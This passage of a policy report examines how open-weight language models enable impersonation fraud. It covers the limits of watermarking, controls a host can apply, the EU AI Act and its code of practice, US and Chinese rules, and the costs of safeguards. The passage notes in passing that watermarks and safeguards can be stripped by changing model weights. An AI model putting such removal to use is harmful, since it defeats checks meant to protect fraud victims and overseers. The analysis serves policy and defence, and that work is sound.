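Tracing messages is even harder than tracing models. A closed service can add a hidden statistical pattern, called a watermark, to the text it produces. Tse and colleagues explain that someone running an open-weight model can leave out the watermark or remove it by changing the weights. A bank therefore can't take a missing watermark as evidence that a person wrote an email.

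Hosting companies can do more about impersonation because they see requests and can act on patterns in them. A host could verify customers who send large volumes of messages, limit new accounts, and look for any account that writes in many people's names. Tse and colleagues expect hosting platforms to share responsibility for yellow-zone models, and propose that the industry share warnings about misuse. A host that finds a fraud group could then warn other hosts before the group moves to one of them.

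These controls cost money and reduce customers' privacy, and a stricter host may lose business to a more permissive one. They would mainly stop people who lack the money or skill to run a suitable model themselves.

### What the law asks of developers

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets duties for all providers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones. Providers must prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on their models. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

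The Act exempts some open-weight providers from the first two duties. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows use, modification and distribution, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A licence with a long list of forbidden uses may not qualify. The exemption could therefore give developers a reason to drop a ban on impersonation from their licences, although they could still explain in a model card what the model will and won't do.

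Providers lose the exemption if their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a threshold that probably covers the largest open-weight models but not most small ones. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them against attack, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering.

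A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, explains how providers can meet their duties. According to Özcan and colleagues, its drafters recognised that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and instead emphasised safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to businesses that use the model. For models with systemic risk, the code lists four main dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale harmful manipulation. The last might cover a campaign that impersonated news organisations, but almost certainly not a fake email to one clerk.

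American law has placed fewer duties on developers. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's order on reporting and safety standards for advanced AI. That July, Özcan and colleagues found only voluntary federal guidance that could apply to open-weight models, and no enforceable framework written for them. A California law passed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines these risks by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so it leaves out ordinary fraud.

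Chinese rules matter because many leading open-weight models come from China. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say the rules mainly address content control, intellectual property and users' rights. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on some AI technology for creating malicious software and finding security flaws. AsiaOne reported that technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, so the proposal would not withdraw existing models.

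A law requiring developers to test and report their safeguards would be more realistic than one requiring them to prevent impersonation, which they cannot do once people have downloaded the weights. Regulators could also check compliance with a testing and reporting law without monitoring private users.

### Who would bear the cost

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that companies have little incentive to invest in safeguards for open-weight models. The research is expensive and may fail, and even if it succeeds, someone can still remove the safeguards with enough effort. A developer that removes useful data or delays a release bears the losses itself, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who never learn they avoided an attack.

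Competition makes this worse. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after minimal testing. Moonshot accepted a lower hacking score for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but anyone who wanted a model that scored higher on that test could already download DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Common rules could reduce the disadvantage to cautious companies, but only if the rules applied in several countries, because users can download a model from anywhere.

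Strict rules could also harm the smaller developers and researchers who benefit most from open weights. Large companies can more easily pay for auditors and lawyers, so expensive requirements might leave the market to them. Tse and colleagues try to avoid this by reserving the most demanding tests for models near the frontier.

Limiting costly tests to the most capable models is sensible for biological weapons and advanced hacking, where only those models may add much danger. It does little about fraud, which doesn't require a model near the frontier. Extending the tests to less capable models would burden thousands of small projects and wouldn't affect the many existing copies.

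A short disclosure about impersonation would take little enough work to ask of a much wider group. Developers still have a reason not to publish first, since a company that reports a 91% failure rate may look less safe than a competitor that reports nothing. Large customers could change that by refusing to buy from developers or hosts that omit the disclosure.
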